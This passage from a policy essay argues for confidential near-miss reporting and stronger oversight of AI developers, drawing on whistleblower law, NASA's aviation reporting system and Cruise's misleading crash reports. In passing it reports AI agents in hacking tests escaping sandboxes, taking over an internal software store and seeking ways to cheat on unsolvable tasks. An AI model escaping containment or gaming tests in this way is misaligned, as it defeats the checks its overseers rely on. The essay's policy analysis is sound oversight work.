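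A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover reports that a developer failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if nobody had broken a law. Employment contracts could not waive these rights, which matters because developers have used contracts to keep people quiet. In 2024, OpenAI dropped exit terms under which former staff who criticised the company could lose shares they had already earned. Congress appears not to have passed the bill by early December 2026.

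Neither law makes speaking up attractive. An employee who wins a retaliation case may get their job back after years of litigation, and in a small industry the next employer will know about the case. Legal protection therefore probably works best for people who have already decided to leave.

### What aviation does with near misses

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about the near miss.

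The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports in 1976 and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything that seemed unsafe. NASA's analysts remove the names, return a dated slip as proof of filing, and alert the FAA or the industry to urgent hazards.

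The slip gives the sender limited immunity. If the FAA later learns of the mistake another way, it can still record a violation, but it won't fine the person or suspend their licence. To qualify, the person must have filed within ten days and committed no other violation in the previous five years. The mistake must have been unintentional, and the immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents or cases that show a lack of competence.

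NASA has received more than two million reports and gets roughly 100,000 in a normal year. This volume is strong evidence that people will report near misses when the recipient can't punish them. It is weaker evidence that reporting prevents crashes, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades. The reports also can't show how common a problem is, since people choose what to send.

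Some of the design would work well for AI. Reports should go to a body that cannot sue or fine, which is a reason not to copy Illinois, where they go to the attorney general. A short deadline rewards people who report while still unsure. The United crew's experience also has a close parallel in AI, where Anthropic discovered its own break-ins within three days of hearing about OpenAI's.

Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI than in aviation. Hundreds of thousands of pilots and other aviation workers can use NASA's system, but perhaps ten companies train the most capable models. If a bulletin in July had said that agents had taken over an internal software store during a hacking test, rivals could probably have guessed the company, and a leak would have reached customers within days.

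The immunity would also need a different form. Pilots fear losing their licences, but AI engineers have no licence to lose and worry more about their employers, who in turn worry about lawsuits. A reporting system for AI would therefore have to protect the company, perhaps by keeping the report itself out of court, as CISA has proposed for CIRCIA.

Having few developers also helps, because one office could telephone all of them in an afternoon and ask each to search its logs for the same behaviour. Airlines have done something similar on a larger scale since 2007, pooling safety data through a programme that MITRE, a nonprofit, operates for the FAA. Rivals share because each can see the industry's problems without seeing which airline had them. With only ten developers, details could more easily identify the one involved, so a similar programme for AI would have to release less detail to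 the public than to the participants.

### The missing twenty feet

Confidential reporting helps a company that wants to be honest with less harm to itself. The nearest precedent for a company that gives a misleading account is Cruise, a self-driving taxi company owned by General Motors.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about twenty feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise showed reporters a video that ended before the dragging, and its written reports to the federal road safety agency did not mention the dragging.

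Cruise said it had shown the full video to California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day, but the department denied seeing the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had intended to rely on the video to show what happened. Poor internet connections may have kept officials from seeing all of it, and no one from Cruise described the dragging to them, although more than 100 employees already knew about it.

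The Californian department discovered the omission because it heard about the dragging from another government agency and asked for the footage. On October 24, it suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers, partly for misrepresenting the safety of its vehicles.

Cruise agreed to pay only about $2.1 million in fines: $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency and $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of submitting a false report. Losing the permits did Cruise far more damage. The chief executive resigned within a month of the suspension, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

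Most of the conditions that exposed Cruise don't exist for AI developers. The car's cameras had produced one clear record, two agencies could compare what the company had told them, and a woman's injuries made it undeniable that something had happened. An agent's transcripts might serve as the record, but they can run to millions of words, and a regulator has to know about an incident before it can ask for them.

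Developers also don't need a permit to test or train a model, so no American regulator can stop a developer's tests as quickly as California stopped Cruise's cars. A court might order changes after a lawsuit, as California is asking one to do in OpenAI's case, but that would take much longer. If a developer misled an official about an incident, a law could allow the tests involved to be paused until an outsider had checked them. A six-week pause would cost a leading developer much more than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million.

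### Would tougher checks backfire?

The most common worry about more scrutiny is that candid developers will be punished and others will learn to keep quiet. The answer is to treat early reports differently from misleading statements. A developer that reported a near miss within days could get protection for the report, while one that hid it or described it falsely would get none and would face a heavier penalty. The FAA has a similar arrangement with pilots. The protection would not, and probably should not, block claims from victims who had suffered real losses.

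Developers might also run fewer or easier hacking tests if every escape got them into trouble. This is a serious drawback, because a test that no agent could escape from may reveal little about what agents would do elsewhere. But the trouble in July came partly from poor test design. The creators of the hacking test behind the Hugging Face attack estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks can't be solved by the permitted route, and Wijk and colleagues think this led agents to look for ways to cheat. Better containment and solvable tasks would make such tests safer without making them less demanding. Regulators could also require hard tests, so that developers would gain nothing by avoiding them.

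Companies' concerns about security are better founded. An evaluator with employee-like access is another person whom a spy could recruit or hack, and METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one incident and probed METR's publicly accessible systems in the other. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A central collection of near-miss reports would be an even better target, since it would describe how agents had escaped several companies' sandboxes.

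Keeping technical details out of the first report and giving developers a short time to fix flaws before publication can reduce most of this risk. But some precautions would weaken the check. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also stop evaluators from comparing what they saw at two companies, a comparison that might reveal the same kind of agent escaping from both. A public office would then need enough detail from each evaluator to make the comparison.
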